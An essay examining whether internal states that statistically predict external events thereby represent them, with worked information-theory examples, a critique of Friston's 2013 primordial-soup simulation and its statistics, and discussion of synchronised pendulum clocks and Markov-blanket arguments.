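# When internal states predict external events, do they represent them?

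## What dependence, prediction and representation mean

In neuroscience, machine learning and the philosophy of mind, a representation is an internal state of a system that is about something and can be accurate or inaccurate. Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality, which is unrelated to having an intention. No instrument detects this property, but researchers can measure how a system's internal states vary with its surroundings. The two often vary together so closely that someone who records only the internal states can work out what is happening outside.

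Suppose a neuroscientist records the activity of cells in a monkey's brain while dots drift across a screen. She cannot see the screen, but she can usually tell the dots' direction from the recording alone. Does the activity represent the motion? Rupert (2018) asks this in *Representation and mental representation* about the middle temporal visual area, a region of the cortex that responds to movement. The question also arises for systems that nobody would call minds, such as a 2013 simulation by the neuroscientist Karl Friston in which the states of some particles predicted the motion of others at a distance.

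Cognitive science has no agreed way to decide whether a state that predicts an event also represents it. The field explains abilities such as recognising a face by appealing to internal representations, but as Heemskerk (2024) points out in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, it has no general theory of what makes a given state represent a given thing. We can say exactly what the neuroscientist's success establishes, so this section starts there.

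### Dependence and its measure

Two variables are statistically dependent when knowing the value of one changes the probabilities of the other. Dependence is symmetric, and it does not require either variable to cause the other. Mutual information, a quantity from Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, measures dependence in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. It is zero only when the variables are independent.

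Suppose that a sealed box contains a switch and that someone outside the box tosses a fair coin again and again. On 90% of tosses the switch matches the coin (on for heads, off for tails), and on the other 10% it does not. An observer who has not looked at the switch faces one full bit of uncertainty about each toss. Once she looks, she can bet on the matching side at nine to one, and the binary entropy function, given here as MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, writes it, measures the uncertainty that remains:

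H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

With p = 0.1 the two terms come to 0.332 and 0.137, so H(0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits. The switch has removed the rest:

1 − H(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits

Engineers call this arrangement a binary symmetric channel. MacKay's example is a faulty disk drive that flips one stored bit in ten, and Roos's *Information-Theoretic Modeling* gives the channel's capacity as 1 − H(p). The figure is lower than the switch's frequent matches might suggest because the observer never knows which tenth of the tosses are mismatched.

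If we rewire the switch so that it matches the coin on only 10% of tosses, the mutual information is still 0.53 bits, because an observer who knows about the rewiring can bet on the opposite outcome. The mutual information is zero only when the switch matches the coin half the time. Mutual information measures how strongly two things are related, but not whether one of them is right about the other.

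Nor does it have a direction. For a particular pair of states x and y, the formula that Sebastián and Artiga, in *Information and Metacognition*, discuss is

log₂ [ P(x and y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

and the mutual information of two variables is the average of this quantity over all their pairs of states. By Bayes' rule the ratio in the brackets equals P(x given y)/P(x), and it also equals P(y given x)/P(y). Swapping x and y changes nothing. The coin therefore carries 0.53 bits about the switch, exactly as much as the switch carries about the coin.

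Dependence is symmetric, even though smoke can be a much better guide to fire than fire is to smoke. Suppose a hillside has a fire on 5% of days, visible smoke on 2% and both on 1.9%. Fire is then 95% probable given smoke, while smoke is only 38% probable given fire. The gap exists only because fires are more common than visible smoke. Each raises the other's probability by a factor of 19, so these probabilities don't determine which is the sign and which is the thing signified.

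Representation, by contrast, is asymmetric. A street map represents a town, but the town does not represent the map, even if someone could reconstruct either one from the other. Many theorists attribute this difference to use. Mutual information relates only two things, but on a view reported in *Predictive Processing and the Representation Wars* (Williams, 2017), representation relates three: a vehicle (the internal state), a target, and a system that uses the vehicle to direct its behaviour towards the target.

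### Where dependence comes from

Dependence between a system's interior and its surroundings commonly arises in one of four ways:

- Something outside causes the internal state. Warm air expands the liquid in a thermometer, so the height of the column predicts the temperature of the room.
- The internal state causes something outside. The position of a washing machine's timer predicts the turning of the drum because the timer controls the motor.
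- A common cause produces both. Low air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also helps to bring on the storm that the needle predicts.
- Chance produces a match between two slowly varying quantities. Over ten years a child's height and the price of a stamp may both rise, and either will then "predict" the other.

The last of these is a feature of the sample, not a real link. When a quantity drifts slowly, each reading is nearly a copy of the one before, so ten thousand readings may contain only a handful of independent observations. A statistical test that treats them all as independent can show a strong association where none exists. The risk grows with the number of internal variables recorded, because among thousands of drifting variables, some combination will almost certainly have drifted in step with the external event. The association usually disappears in fresh data from another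 period.

An experimenter has to change something to tell how two things are actually linked. Warming the thermometer in her hand doesn't warm the room, and pushing the barometer's needle doesn't cause a storm, but turning the timer moves the drum.

Knowing the causal route does not answer the neuroscientist's question. Sailors used barometers to forecast storms for centuries, although neither the needle nor the storm affects the other. One thing can evidently represent another when they are linked only by a common cause, at least where people are there to read the instrument. The timer strongly influences the drum, but that does not show that the timer's position describes what the drum is doing.

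Dependence also passes along chains, within a limit set by the data processing inequality. If one variable affects a third only through a second, the third cannot carry more information about the first than the second does. Suppose the box has a second switch that copies the first correctly 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the coin. The second switch will match the coin on 82% of tosses (both copies right, or both wrong) and carry about 0.32 bits of information about it, compared with 0.53 bits for the first switch.

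This rule is a problem for any attempt to identify representations by how much information a state carries. Cells deep in the visual system can carry no more information about the dots than the eye has passed on to them, yet neuroscientists have better reason to look for a representation of motion in the cortex than in the optic nerve. The stages in between may put this information into a form that later stages can use.

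The inequality also applies from the far end of the chain. The second switch carries 0.32 bits about the coin but 0.53 bits about the first switch, so if a state were about whatever it shares most information with, the second switch would be about the first and not about the coin. Sebastián and Artiga make this point with an example from vision. When a person watches a red object move, one brain state responds to the motion, and a later state combines motion with colour. The later state should depend on the earlier one at least as strongly as on the object, since the object affects it through the earlier state. The later state will also often be active when the visual system mistakes a still object for a moving one. A purely statistical theory then gives no reason to say that the later state represents the object and not the brain's own activity. They allow that unusual conditions could reverse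 the ordering, but a theory of content should not have to depend on them. Heemskerk does identify a state's content with the item that shares the most mutual information with it, but first uses the state's function to narrow the list of candidates.

### What "predict" can mean

When the neuroscientist "predicts" the direction of the dots, she is estimating their present direction, because they are moving while she records. She uses a decoder, a function that takes internal states and returns an estimate of an external variable. An observer fits this function to past examples. Researchers who apply a decoder to an artificial neural network call it a probe. Weiskopf (2021), in *What Decoding Can't Do*, describes how neuroscience borrowed such tools from machine learning and how they acquired the name "mind-reading". The fitted function belongs to the observer, and nothing in the monkey need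 compute it, although the name suggests that the decoder finds a message already written in the brain. *The Predictive Turn in Neuroscience* (2022) treats predictive models as devices that aid decisions and judges them by whether they are adequate for a task. A decoder can meet that standard without explaining how the brain works.

A forecast concerns a later state of the world. The mathematics is the same, with tomorrow's weather in place of today's. The limitation is also the same, since a barometer forecasts storms without any internal process that computes future weather. Some forecasts require only information about the present. If the dots always keep their direction for a second, a decoder that estimates their present direction also forecasts their direction half a second from now. To show that the internal state contains additional information about the future, an experimenter has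 to show that using it improves on the forecast she could make from the present state of the screen alone.

Sometimes the system itself makes the prediction. It estimates an input before it arrives and compares the estimate with the actual input, and the difference changes what the system does next. Predictive processing, a family of theories about the brain, holds that the brain uses models of the world to predict its future sensory input and updates those models using the error (Pain and Mann 2024). Showing that a system predicts in this way requires identifying the estimate, the comparison and the effect of the error inside the system, which an observer can't do just by decoding external events from its internal states.

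Michael Anderson and Anthony Chemero accused supporters of predictive processing of confusing two meanings of "prediction". By Williams's account, they distinguished correlation, where the value of one variable "predicts" another and no model is needed, from hypothesis testing, which requires a model. They argued that the evidence shows at most that the first kind is widespread in the cortex. Williams replies that this doesn't explain why or how the brain anticipates its input. He argues that an animal must anticipate its input to keep its body within the limits of survival, and that it can do so because its brain uses an internal model whose structure resembles that of the environment.

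That is a good reason to look for a model but a weaker reason to think one has been found, because a system can anticipate regular input by simpler means. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular brain area contains such a model, so the reply doesn't undermine Anderson and Chemero's distinction.

### Content and error

The content of a representation is what it represents to be the case, such as that the dots are moving left or that the tank is half full. The representation is accurate if things are that way and misrepresents them if they are not. Rupert, following the philosopher Fred Dretske, treats this capacity to misrepresent as central to the concept of representation. It is also what most clearly distinguishes representation from dependence.

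Tree rings show the difference between dependence and representation. The number of rings in a trunk depends closely on the tree's age, but in a severe drought a tree may add no ring, leaving the count a year short. This slightly weakens the correlation between rings and years, but the tree has made no mistake. If a forester counts the rings and writes "87 years" when the tree is 88, that note is false. Similarly, a theatre's smoke machine weakens the link between smoke and fire, but only a spectator who shouts "fire" has made a mistake.

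A representation can be in error, not just weakly correlated with the facts. Error requires a standard that still applies when the facts depart from it, and probabilities don't supply one. In the box, the switch and coin disagree on 10% of tosses, which reduces the mutual information from 1 bit to 0.53 but doesn't make those tosses mistakes. They would become mistakes if someone declared that "on" means heads. If someone declared instead that it means tails, the other 90% would be the mistakes, even though the statistics would be the same.

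Requiring the dependence to be perfect does not help, because it leaves no room for error. In his early work, Dretske held that a state carries the information that p only if the probability of p, given the state and certain background conditions, is 1. Rupert gives the example of an animal whose internal "cow" state sometimes responds to horses. By Dretske's definition, the state carries only the information that a cow or a horse is present, which is true every time. Any other apparent error would likewise be added to what the state indicates. Dretske accepted this and concluded that states which merely carry information are not yet representations. Sebastián and Artiga object that if the required probability is lower than 1, any particular threshold looks arbitrary.

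Dependence still matters. A state that varied independently of the dots would be a poor candidate for a representation of their motion, and most theories that build content from information keep the dependence and add a further condition, such as a history of learning or evolution, or a role in guiding behaviour. Rupert himself defends a theory of this type. He grants that correlations "permeate nature" but denies that mental representations therefore do. On his account, an indicator becomes a mental representation only inside a system that produces intelligent behaviour, and only if it helps to guide that behaviour partly through its sensitivity to the things it represents. The neuroscientist would therefore have to look beyond her decoder to what the rest of the monkey's brain does with the activity she recorded.

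Showing that internal activity represents an external event would not by itself show that the activity is conscious, just as the fact that a map represents a town does not show that the map has experiences. Even on the higher-order theories that Sebastián and Artiga describe, which explain consciousness through representation, a mental state is conscious only when the subject also represents that state.

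## A simulation whose internal states predicted motion outside

Whoever writes a simulation knows every rule that connects the inside of a system to its surroundings, so what a successful prediction establishes is easier to judge in a simulation than in a brain. *Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013) describes a simulated "primordial soup" of 128 particles that drift, collide and affect one another's chemistry. Friston reported that the internal activity of a cluster of eight particles predicted the movement of particles far outside the cluster. He offered this as support for the claim that any system with the right kind of statistical boundary will appear to infer what lies beyond it.

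### The soup and its boundary

Each particle has a position and a velocity in two dimensions, as well as three electrochemical variables, which could stand for concentrations of chemicals in a large molecule. These three variables follow the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos. Their values never settle into a repeating cycle, and small differences between two runs grow quickly.

Particles interact only when they are within one unit of distance. The average electrochemical state of a particle's neighbours feeds into its equations, and the neighbours also push and pull on it. A strong repulsion keeps particles apart, while a weaker attraction draws together those whose electrochemical states are similar. Friction slows the particles, a pull towards the centre stops them from dispersing, and random fluctuations disturb everything. Friston chose a third of the particles at random and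 prevented them from influencing other particles' electrochemical states. These "functionally closed" particles still respond to their neighbours and exert forces.

He ran the equations for 2,048 simulated seconds. Some settings produce something like a gas and others something like a crystal. With most settings, the particles fly apart, fall back and, after about 1,000 seconds, settle into a cluster but keep moving.

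Friston then looked for a Markov blanket, a set of variables that makes the states on either side of it independent for anyone who knows the values in between. He recorded which particles had come within range of each other at least once during the last 256 seconds, and entered these links in a matrix A, where each column lists the particles that one particle can influence. From this he computed

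B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA

The three terms identify the particles that a given particle influences, the particles that influence it, and the particles that influence the same particles it does. Suppose five particles stand in a row and each affects only its immediate neighbours. If the first is internal, the second is in the blanket because it is a neighbour, and the third is in the blanket because it also acts on the second. The fourth and fifth are external.

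The leading eigenvector of B scores each particle by how densely it is connected to other well-connected particles. Friston called the eight highest-scoring particles internal. The other particles linked to them in B formed the blanket, and the rest were external. His later analysis covers 82 external particles, which leaves 38 in the blanket. He divided the blanket into sensory particles, which external particles can influence, and active particles, which they cannot.

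He chose the number eight, and he acknowledges that one system can contain many blankets. "Internal" therefore describes a position in a network of interactions, and nothing marked these eight particles out as an organism before he analysed them.

*Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020) explains that internal and external states depend on each other through the blanket, and look independent only if we discount those dependencies. In the soup, influences can pass from particle to particle across the 38 in the middle. The equations therefore make some dependence between inside and outside almost certain, but it remains open whether Friston's analysis detected it.

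### Predicting the outer particles

The eight internal particles have 24 electrochemical variables between them. Friston took the values of these variables over the last 512 seconds, along with copies shifted by up to 16 seconds in either direction. He condensed them into 32 patterns, each a weighted mixture of the variables and their shifted copies.

He then used canonical variates analysis to find the weighted sum of the 32 patterns that correlated best with a weighted sum of the two components of one external particle's motion. He repeated this for all 82 external particles and calculated a χ² statistic for each, where a larger value meant a closer fit. For the particle with the best fit, the predicted positions closely follow the actual ones, especially during a large dip at 300 seconds.

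Because such a match might arise by chance, Friston ran the 82 analyses again as a control, with the external motions reversed in time so that the end of each outer particle's path lined up with the beginning of the internal record. Five of the true statistics exceeded the largest of the reversed ones, and he put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.00052. He compared the result to the way we hear distant events through sound waves, and his method to brain mapping, in which researchers look for neural activity that depends on motion in the visual field.

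Internal fluctuations seemed to emerge before the dip they predicted, "as would be anticipated if internal events are modelling external events". But the shifted copies undermine this observation, because each pattern mixes activity from 16 seconds before a given moment to 16 seconds after it. A pattern's value ten seconds before the dip can include activity from six seconds after the dip. A disturbance that reached the cluster late could therefore appear early in the patterns. To demonstrate anticipation, Friston would have had to build the patterns from past activity alone and show that they improved on a forecast from the outer particle's earlier positions.

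The time windows don't match either. He identified the blanket from contacts in the last 256 seconds, but the prediction covers 512. A particle that he classed as external might have touched an internal one during the first half of that period, and any dependence arising from that contact would not have passed through the blanket. This may matter little in a soup that had largely settled, but using the same window for both steps would have removed the doubt.

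Friston found it remarkable that the best-predicted particle was also the farthest from the cluster. Influence has to travel through the particles in between, so by the data processing inequality we might have expected the nearest external particles to be predicted best. The inequality does not rule out his result, because he tested the motion of one particle at a time, and the information closer in might have been spread over many particles or carried by their chemistry. But the outer particles may also have been predicted best because they have the most room to move, and some of them make large, rare excursions that are easy to match by accident.

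### Slow series that match by accident

In 1926 the statistician Udny Yule described the problem, which he called nonsense correlations, using an apparent correlation between death rates and the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England. In 2021 the neuroscientist Guido Meijer showed satirically that such correlations also occur in neuroscience. He found that the activity of 70% of the neurons he examined in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency, according to The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them*.

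Spurious correlations are easy to produce. *Population Size Predicts Lexical Diversity, but so Does the Mean Sea Level* reports 10,000 simulated random walks with a general upward drift. More than half correlated above 0.75 with the global mean sea level. When the comparison used year-to-year changes instead of levels, no correlation exceeded 0.37.

Spurious relationships are even more likely when an analysis can combine several slowly changing series, as Friston's could with 32 patterns. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated just ten neurons over 200 trials of a behavioural task. Their firing rates drifted slowly, as did the animal's simulated running speed, but the two were unconnected. Yet a weighted sum of the ten rates reproduced the running speed almost perfectly. The relationship was significant in all 1,000 simulations under the usual F-test, which treats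 the trials as independent.

Harris argues that the mistake starts with the definition of correlation. A real correlation between two slow series recurs when the experiment is repeated, so a good fit within one session cannot establish it, however many time points the session contains. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* (Yuan and Shou, 2024) draws a similar distinction between "correlation", a number computed from two series, and "dependence", a hypothesis about the processes that produced them.

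An obvious remedy is to fit the weights on one part of a recording and test them on the rest. Harris tried this on unrelated series with two targets, the running speed and a "block" variable that switched between two values every 50 to 70 trials. The table gives the percentage of simulations in which each method found a relationship that did not exist.

| Method | Block variable | Running speed |
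|---|---|---|
| F-test that treats trials as independent | 100% | 100% |
| Testing on trials picked at random | 100% | 100% |
| Testing on stretches of consecutive trials | 54% | 92% |
| Testing only on trials later than the fitted ones | 1% | 61% |
| Conservative shift test | 2.7% | 2.9% |

Testing on separate data fails because a slow drift in one part of the session usually continues into the next, so weights that exploit an accidental match keep working for a while. Removing the drift first is also unreliable. Taking year-to-year changes works for random walks, whose steps are independent, but Harris still found too many false positives after subtracting from each value what a simple model predicted from the previous one. Neural recordings contain jumps and losses of signal that such models don't capture.

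The shift test in the last row slides one series against the other. If the two series are related, activity should match simultaneous behaviour better than behaviour from some trials earlier or later. Neighbouring shifts are nearly identical, so they don't count as separate comparisons. With r shifts in each direction, Yuan and Shou rank the unshifted match among all 2r + 1 alignments but divide its rank by r + 1. They prove that this keeps false positives at or below the chosen rate if one series is stationary, meaning its statistics do not change over time.

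Harris prefers two other designs. If the experimenter generated one of the series at random, she can generate thousands more by the same rule and check whether the neurons predict the real one better than the substitutes. This doesn't work directly when stimuli depend on what the animal did earlier. *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023) presents a modified test for that case. If nobody controlled either series, the experimenter can record at least five sessions and check whether activity fits behaviour from the same session better than behaviour from the other sessions.

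### The reversed control and its p-value

Reversal is much better than no control, although it is not among the ten methods Harris compared. It leaves the drift in each series intact and breaks only their alignment. A rising line becomes a falling line, which a fitted mixture can match just as well by changing the sign of a weight. If the soup had contained only steady trends, the reversed analysis would have done as well as the true one, and Friston would have seen that something was wrong.

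But reversing the motion does change the shape of events. A particle that receives a sudden jolt and slowly drifts back becomes, in reverse, a particle that slowly drifts out and suddenly returns. Friction and the Lorenz equations both make the soup's behaviour look different when it runs backwards. Forward-running internal patterns might therefore fit forward-running motion better than reversed motion even if the two were unrelated. Most of the agreement also comes from a few large dips. *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that a high correlation is much stronger evidence of a real link between two complicated series than between two simple ones, because simple shapes are common.

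Friston's p-value has problems of its own. He treats each of the 82 true statistics as having a 1 in 82 chance of exceeding the largest reversed one. If the 82 are independent, the number that do so by chance follows a binomial distribution:

P(five or more) ≈ 0.0034

P(six or more) ≈ 0.00052

The published figure is the probability of six or more, but he found five. The error probably comes from misreading the cumulative distribution, and it makes the result look more than six times as unlikely as it should.

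The calculation also treats the largest reversed statistic as a fixed bar, when it is the highest of 82 random values and could happen to be low. Suppose instead that the true and reversed statistics are interchangeable, so that any ordering of all 164 is equally likely. Five or more true values will then beat every reversed value only if the five highest of the 164 are all true ones:

(82 × 81 × 80 × 79 × 78) / (164 × 163 × 162 × 161 × 160) ≈ 0.029

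That is still below the conventional threshold of 0.05, but about 56 times the published figure.

Even this is too favourable, because the particles are not separate witnesses. They push one another around, and all 82 analyses use the same 32 patterns. If one disturbance swept five outer particles along together, the five successes are really one. In the extreme case, where all the outer particles moved as a single body, Friston would have had one true statistic and one reversed statistic, and the true one would come out larger half the time by luck. The general formula that Yuan and Shou give for tests of this type leads to the same place:

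p = (N≥ + 1) / (N + 1)

Here N is the number of randomised versions of the data, and N≥ is the number that match at least as well as the original. A single reversal provides only one randomised version, so p cannot fall below 1/2. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19.

The soup lies somewhere between 82 independent particles and one rigid body, and the published analysis does not show where, so the result is suggestive at best. Friston made his code public, though, and the simulation is easy to repeat. Someone could run twenty soups with fresh random numbers and test whether the inside of each soup fits its own outside better than it fits the outside of another soup. Slow drift would inflate both fits equally. They could also run one soup twice with identical random fluctuations, nudge a single outer particle in the second run, and watch when the internal states begin to differ between runs. Chaos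 would eventually magnify any nudge, so the early response would be the informative part.

Friston analysed the soup again in *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), using a different method. For each moment, he averaged the internal states over all the times when the blanket was in a similar state, and did the same for the external states. He then fitted a curve to predict the external averages from the internal ones. He reports 24 pairs of patterns, many with extremely high correlations, and concludes that average internal states can represent average external states with remarkable fidelity.

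The averaging could produce much of this agreement. Both sets of averages use the same weights, which depend only on the blanket, so both follow its slow changes even if nothing else connects them. A close match is then easy to find because each side has many variables to combine. Reversing or mismatching the series would have shown how much of the correlation remained, but this analysis reports no such control.

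### Damaging the cluster

The 2013 paper also describes a different type of experiment, in which Friston took the soup at 2,048 seconds and ran it for another 512 seconds under four conditions. In one he changed nothing, and the cluster held its shape. In the others he made the active, sensory or internal particles functionally closed, so they could no longer influence their neighbours' chemistry, and each time the structure broke up. Damaged active particles left the interior, and sensory particles moved in. Damaged sensory particles drifted outwards, and damaged internal particles migrated through the blanket and beyond it.

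Unlike the correlations, these interventions support the causal conclusion that the cluster needs its electrochemical interactions to stay together. This is unsurprising, because particles in the soup attract each other only when their electrochemical states agree, and a closed particle can't bring its neighbours into agreement with itself. In the undamaged soup, the particles that Friston closed at the start ended up at the edge, and he never saw a closed particle among the internal ones. The lesions gave the same result for particles that began nearer the middle.

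Friston's lesions do not test whether the cluster uses information about distant motion. Closing a particle removes all its electrochemical influence, including whatever holds the structure together, so the structure could collapse even if the particle represented nothing. A more telling experiment would leave the interactions in place and alter only the pattern that predicted an outer particle's movement. If the pattern served as a representation, the cluster should then respond as though the particle had moved differently. Friston followed the particles' positions in the damaged soups but did not repeat the prediction there, so it is unknown whether his decoder would have failed.

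### From dependence to representation

Even if better statistics confirmed the dependence, that would not establish that the internal events represent anything. Friston tested for dependence because, if internal events represent external events, the two "should exhibit a significant statistical dependency". This makes dependence a necessary condition for representation, so finding none would have been evidence against representation. But it does not make dependence sufficient, since the events could be dependent for other reasons.

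A test result can still support a hypothesis without proving it, if the result would have been less likely were the hypothesis false. This result would have been almost as likely, because chains of interacting particles connect the cluster to the rest of the soup. We should therefore expect some dependence between the two whether or not the cluster's internal states represent anything.

A later paper in the same tradition, *The inner screen model of consciousness* (2023), turns the condition into a definition. On this definition, an internal state represents an external one "if, and only if" the two covary lawfully, so that changes in the first track changes in the second. This closes the gap in the argument, but it also means that every thermometer represents the temperature of the room. And since covariation runs both ways, only the word "track" keeps the definition from implying that the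 outer particles represent the inner ones.

It is also hard to say what the eight particles would represent. Each of the 82 analyses applies its own weights to the same 32 patterns, and those weights are part of Friston's decoder. One set gives an estimate of the movement of a particle on the left edge, and another gives an estimate for a particle on the right. Nothing in the soup is known to apply either set. There is also no obvious way for the cluster to be wrong. When the predicted line misses the actual position, the decoder's estimate is poor, but the soup contains no standard by which the particles' states would be mistaken.

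Friston's wording is often more cautious than his comparison with hearing. He writes that the blanket gives internal states an "apparent capacity" to represent hidden states, so that they "appear to infer" the causes of what reaches them. He even says the soup's self-maintenance is as illusory as the minimisation process he uses to describe it. On this reading, he claims only that we can describe the soup as if it were making inferences. The simulation is compatible with that claim, but when he presents the result he drops the qualification and writes that internal states "infer or register distant events".

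Friston also asks whether the internal states predict outside events or cause them. Influence passes through the blanket in both directions, so the cluster's activity might precede a distant movement because it helped to cause it. The same question arises in vision, he notes, because a neural response may result from an event in the world or from the viewer's own eye movements. He doesn't answer the question for the soup. He attributes the match to synchronisation, in which neither side leads. His example is the pendulum clocks that Christiaan Huygens saw synchronise through the beam that held them.

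## Pendulum clocks that synchronise

In 1665, Huygens saw his two clocks fall into step, with one pendulum swinging left whenever the other swung right. If he disturbed them, they drifted back into the same pattern. Each swing slightly moved the beam that supported both clocks, and this nudged the other pendulum. Physicists have since found similar behaviour in many coupled systems. They call it generalised synchrony when the state of one system becomes a function of the state of the other, even if the two move differently.

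Someone who can see only one of the clocks can work out what the other is doing. If the clocks keep in step to within a hundredth of a cycle, each carries log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits about the other's place in its cycle, compared with the 0.53 bits that the switch carried about the coin. Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2016), in *The anticipating brain is not a scientist*, argued that we can explain both this match and the one Friston reported in his soup without mentioning inference.

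### Does one clock infer the other?

They point out that, on Friston's principles, we would have to call one clock internal, the other external and the beam a Markov blanket. The internal clock would be a "generative model" of the external one (a model of how hidden causes produce what reaches the blanket), and by synchronising with the external clock it would be inferring that clock's state.

Bruineberg and colleagues accept that we can describe the clocks this way but see no need to. Whether the clocks synchronise depends on the whole arrangement. Their periods must be similar, and the beam must be neither too rigid nor too flexible. Each pendulum then adjusts to the other until they settle, and neither clock needs a hypothesis about the other at any stage. In their view, what Friston calls inference is just the process by which two things come to share a lot of information. Inference in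 the ordinary sense, by contrast, relates states that already represent something.

They also stress that the case is symmetric. If we relabel the clocks so that the right one is internal and the left one external, the explanation stays the same. So if the left clock represents the right one because the two are synchronised, the right clock also represents the left one, for the same reason and to the same degree.

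We can easily build an asymmetrical pair. A radio-controlled clock follows a signal from a distant transmitter and has no effect on it. This removes the reason to say that the transmitter knows about the clock, but it doesn't show that the clock knows about the transmitter, since a thermometer depends on the temperature of the room in the same one-sided way.

Bruineberg and colleagues' appeal to simplicity is weaker than their appeal to symmetry. Mechanics and electronics explain everything that happens inside a pocket calculator, yet some of its states stand for numbers, so a complete physical explanation doesn't rule out representation. The appeal to simplicity works better for the clocks, because the inferential description adds no predictions to those based on the coupling and identifies no part of one clock whose function is to stand for the other. Bruineberg and colleagues leave open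 whether some abilities, such as planning for absent or future things, require representations.

They are less careful about the beam, which they take to be a Markov blanket because the clocks fail to synchronise when someone holds it still. This shows that the clocks influence each other through the beam, but a blanket must also make them independent once its state is known. When two equal pendulums swing in exact opposition, their pushes cancel and the beam hardly moves. Its present position then gives almost no information about either clock, although each clock's state can still be inferred from the other's. The beam's history is more informative, but if the beam is rigid, its motion gives only the sum of the two pushes, so anyone who learns one push can subtract it to find the other. Friston's division of a blanket into sensory and active parts also excludes any part that both sides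 push directly, as the clocks push the beam. The philosophical argument is unaffected, since it needs only clocks that influence each other through the beam, but the difference between carrying an influence and making the clocks independent matters again in the technical dispute below.

### The general claim

The free energy principle starts from the observation that anything that persists keeps returning to a limited range of states. A human body is nearly always close to 37°C, and a body temperature of 10°C would be extraordinarily improbable. The surprisal of a state is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a system that lasts must keep its surprisal low on average. Free energy adds a second term:

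free energy = surprisal + divergence

The divergence measures how far a probability distribution q over external states is from their actual distribution given the state of the blanket. It is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprisal.

Each blanket state has a corresponding average internal state and a distribution of external states. In *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, Friston, Wiese and Hobson (2020) pair the two and call the distribution, q, a belief that the average internal state encodes. If q is exactly the distribution of external states given the blanket state, the divergence is zero, and keeping surprisal low amounts to keeping free energy low. A system that merely persists will then look as if it were revising its beliefs to fit what reaches its boundary. In *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, Friston offers this as a reason to interpret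 the internal states of any such system as representing its external states.

Most of these steps concern probabilities. The theorist introduces the word "belief" by making the pairing. The pairing is based on the fact that internal and external states both vary with the blanket.

### The synchronisation map

Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, turn the pairing into a function, which they call the synchronisation map. It takes the expected internal state, given the blanket, to the expected external state, given the same blanket:

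σ(E[internal | blanket]) = E[external | blanket]

Such a function exists only if any two blanket states with the same expected internal state also have the same expected external state. A creature with sensors for light and warmth, but whose interior responds only to warmth, would fail this condition. A bright day and a dark night at the same temperature produce the same expected internal state but different expected external states, and a function can give only one output for each input. Da Costa and colleagues compare this to how many different patterns on the retina can lead to the same signal in the visual cortex. They show that in Gaussian systems with randomly chosen connections, the function is virtually certain to exist if the interior has at least as many dimensions as the blanket. The 2013 soup had eight internal particles and 38 blanket particles, so this result does not guarantee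 that the function exists there.

Even when the map exists, it may say little about how well the inside tracks the outside. Suppose the blanket is a single quantity b with mean 0 and variance 1, and

external = 0.8b + noise

internal = 0.5b + noise

The two noises are independent and scaled so that the external and internal states also have a variance of 1. The expected external state is 0.8b and the expected internal state is 0.5b, so the map multiplies by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The map is exact for every value of b.

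An observer who can see the internal state but not the blanket should not use this map. The covariance of the internal and external states is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the internal state has a variance of 1, so her best estimate of the external state is 0.4 times the internal one. If the internal state is 1, she should guess 0.4. The map gives 1.6 because the expected internal state is 1 only when b is 2, but an actual internal state of 1 usually occurs when b is much lower and the noise is positive.

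The difference is large. If she ignores the internal state and always guesses 0, her mean squared error is 1. Using the best estimate reduces it to 0.84, while using the synchronisation map raises it to 2.28. The correlation between the two states is 0.4, so the information they share is

−½ log₂(1 − 0.4²) ≈ 0.13 bits

If we weaken the internal state's dependence on the blanket from 0.5b to 0.01b and add noise to restore its variance, the map is still exact, now with a slope of 80. But the internal and external states share only about 0.00005 bits of information. The map relates averages, and averaging removes the noise that limits what we can infer from a single internal state.

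The map also doesn't need anything like a perceiver. Warm weather brings bathers to a lake and lowers gas bills in a nearby town. If both vary linearly with temperature, a synchronisation map takes the expected number of bathers to the expected gas bill, with temperature as the blanket. The map can also be inverted, so that gas bills "encode" bathers. Any common cause with linear effects on two quantities provides such a map in both directions.

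### The dispute over Markov blankets

Critics have also questioned whether the conditions for this argument hold as widely as Friston claimed. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) distinguished two conditions that are both called a Markov blanket, which Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer summarise in *Laying down a forking path*. The first requires that the inside and outside affect each other only through the blanket. The second requires that, in the system's long-run probability distribution, the inside and outside are independent given the present state of the blanket.

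A house shows why restricting the influences does not guarantee independence. Suppose that heat reaches a room only through a thick wall. We measure the outdoor, wall and room temperatures from their long-run averages and let them change as follows, with random disturbances of equal strength:

rate of change of outdoors = −outdoors + noise

rate of change of wall = outdoors − wall + noise

rate of change of room = wall − room + noise

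The outdoor air affects the room only through the wall, yet their temperatures are not independent given the wall's present temperature. If it is hot outside, the wall has probably been warming up, so it was cooler a little while ago. The room lags behind the wall, so it is likely to be cooler too. Among moments when the wall has the same temperature, the correlation between outdoor and room temperatures is about −0.04. This correlation is small, but the argument that pairs internal states with beliefs requires the two to be independent.

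Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examined simple linear systems of this kind and found that the blanket condition held only in a narrow range of cases. They also objected that the argument confuses the average motion of the internal states with the motion of their average. In the house, these go in opposite directions. When the wall is one degree above its average, the room is typically 0.58 degrees above its own, so on average it is warming towards the wall. The outdoor air is typically only 0.33 degrees above its average, so the wall is cooling, and the expected room temperature given the wall falls with it. If the expected internal state encodes the belief, a law about how internal states move on average does not describe how the belief changes.

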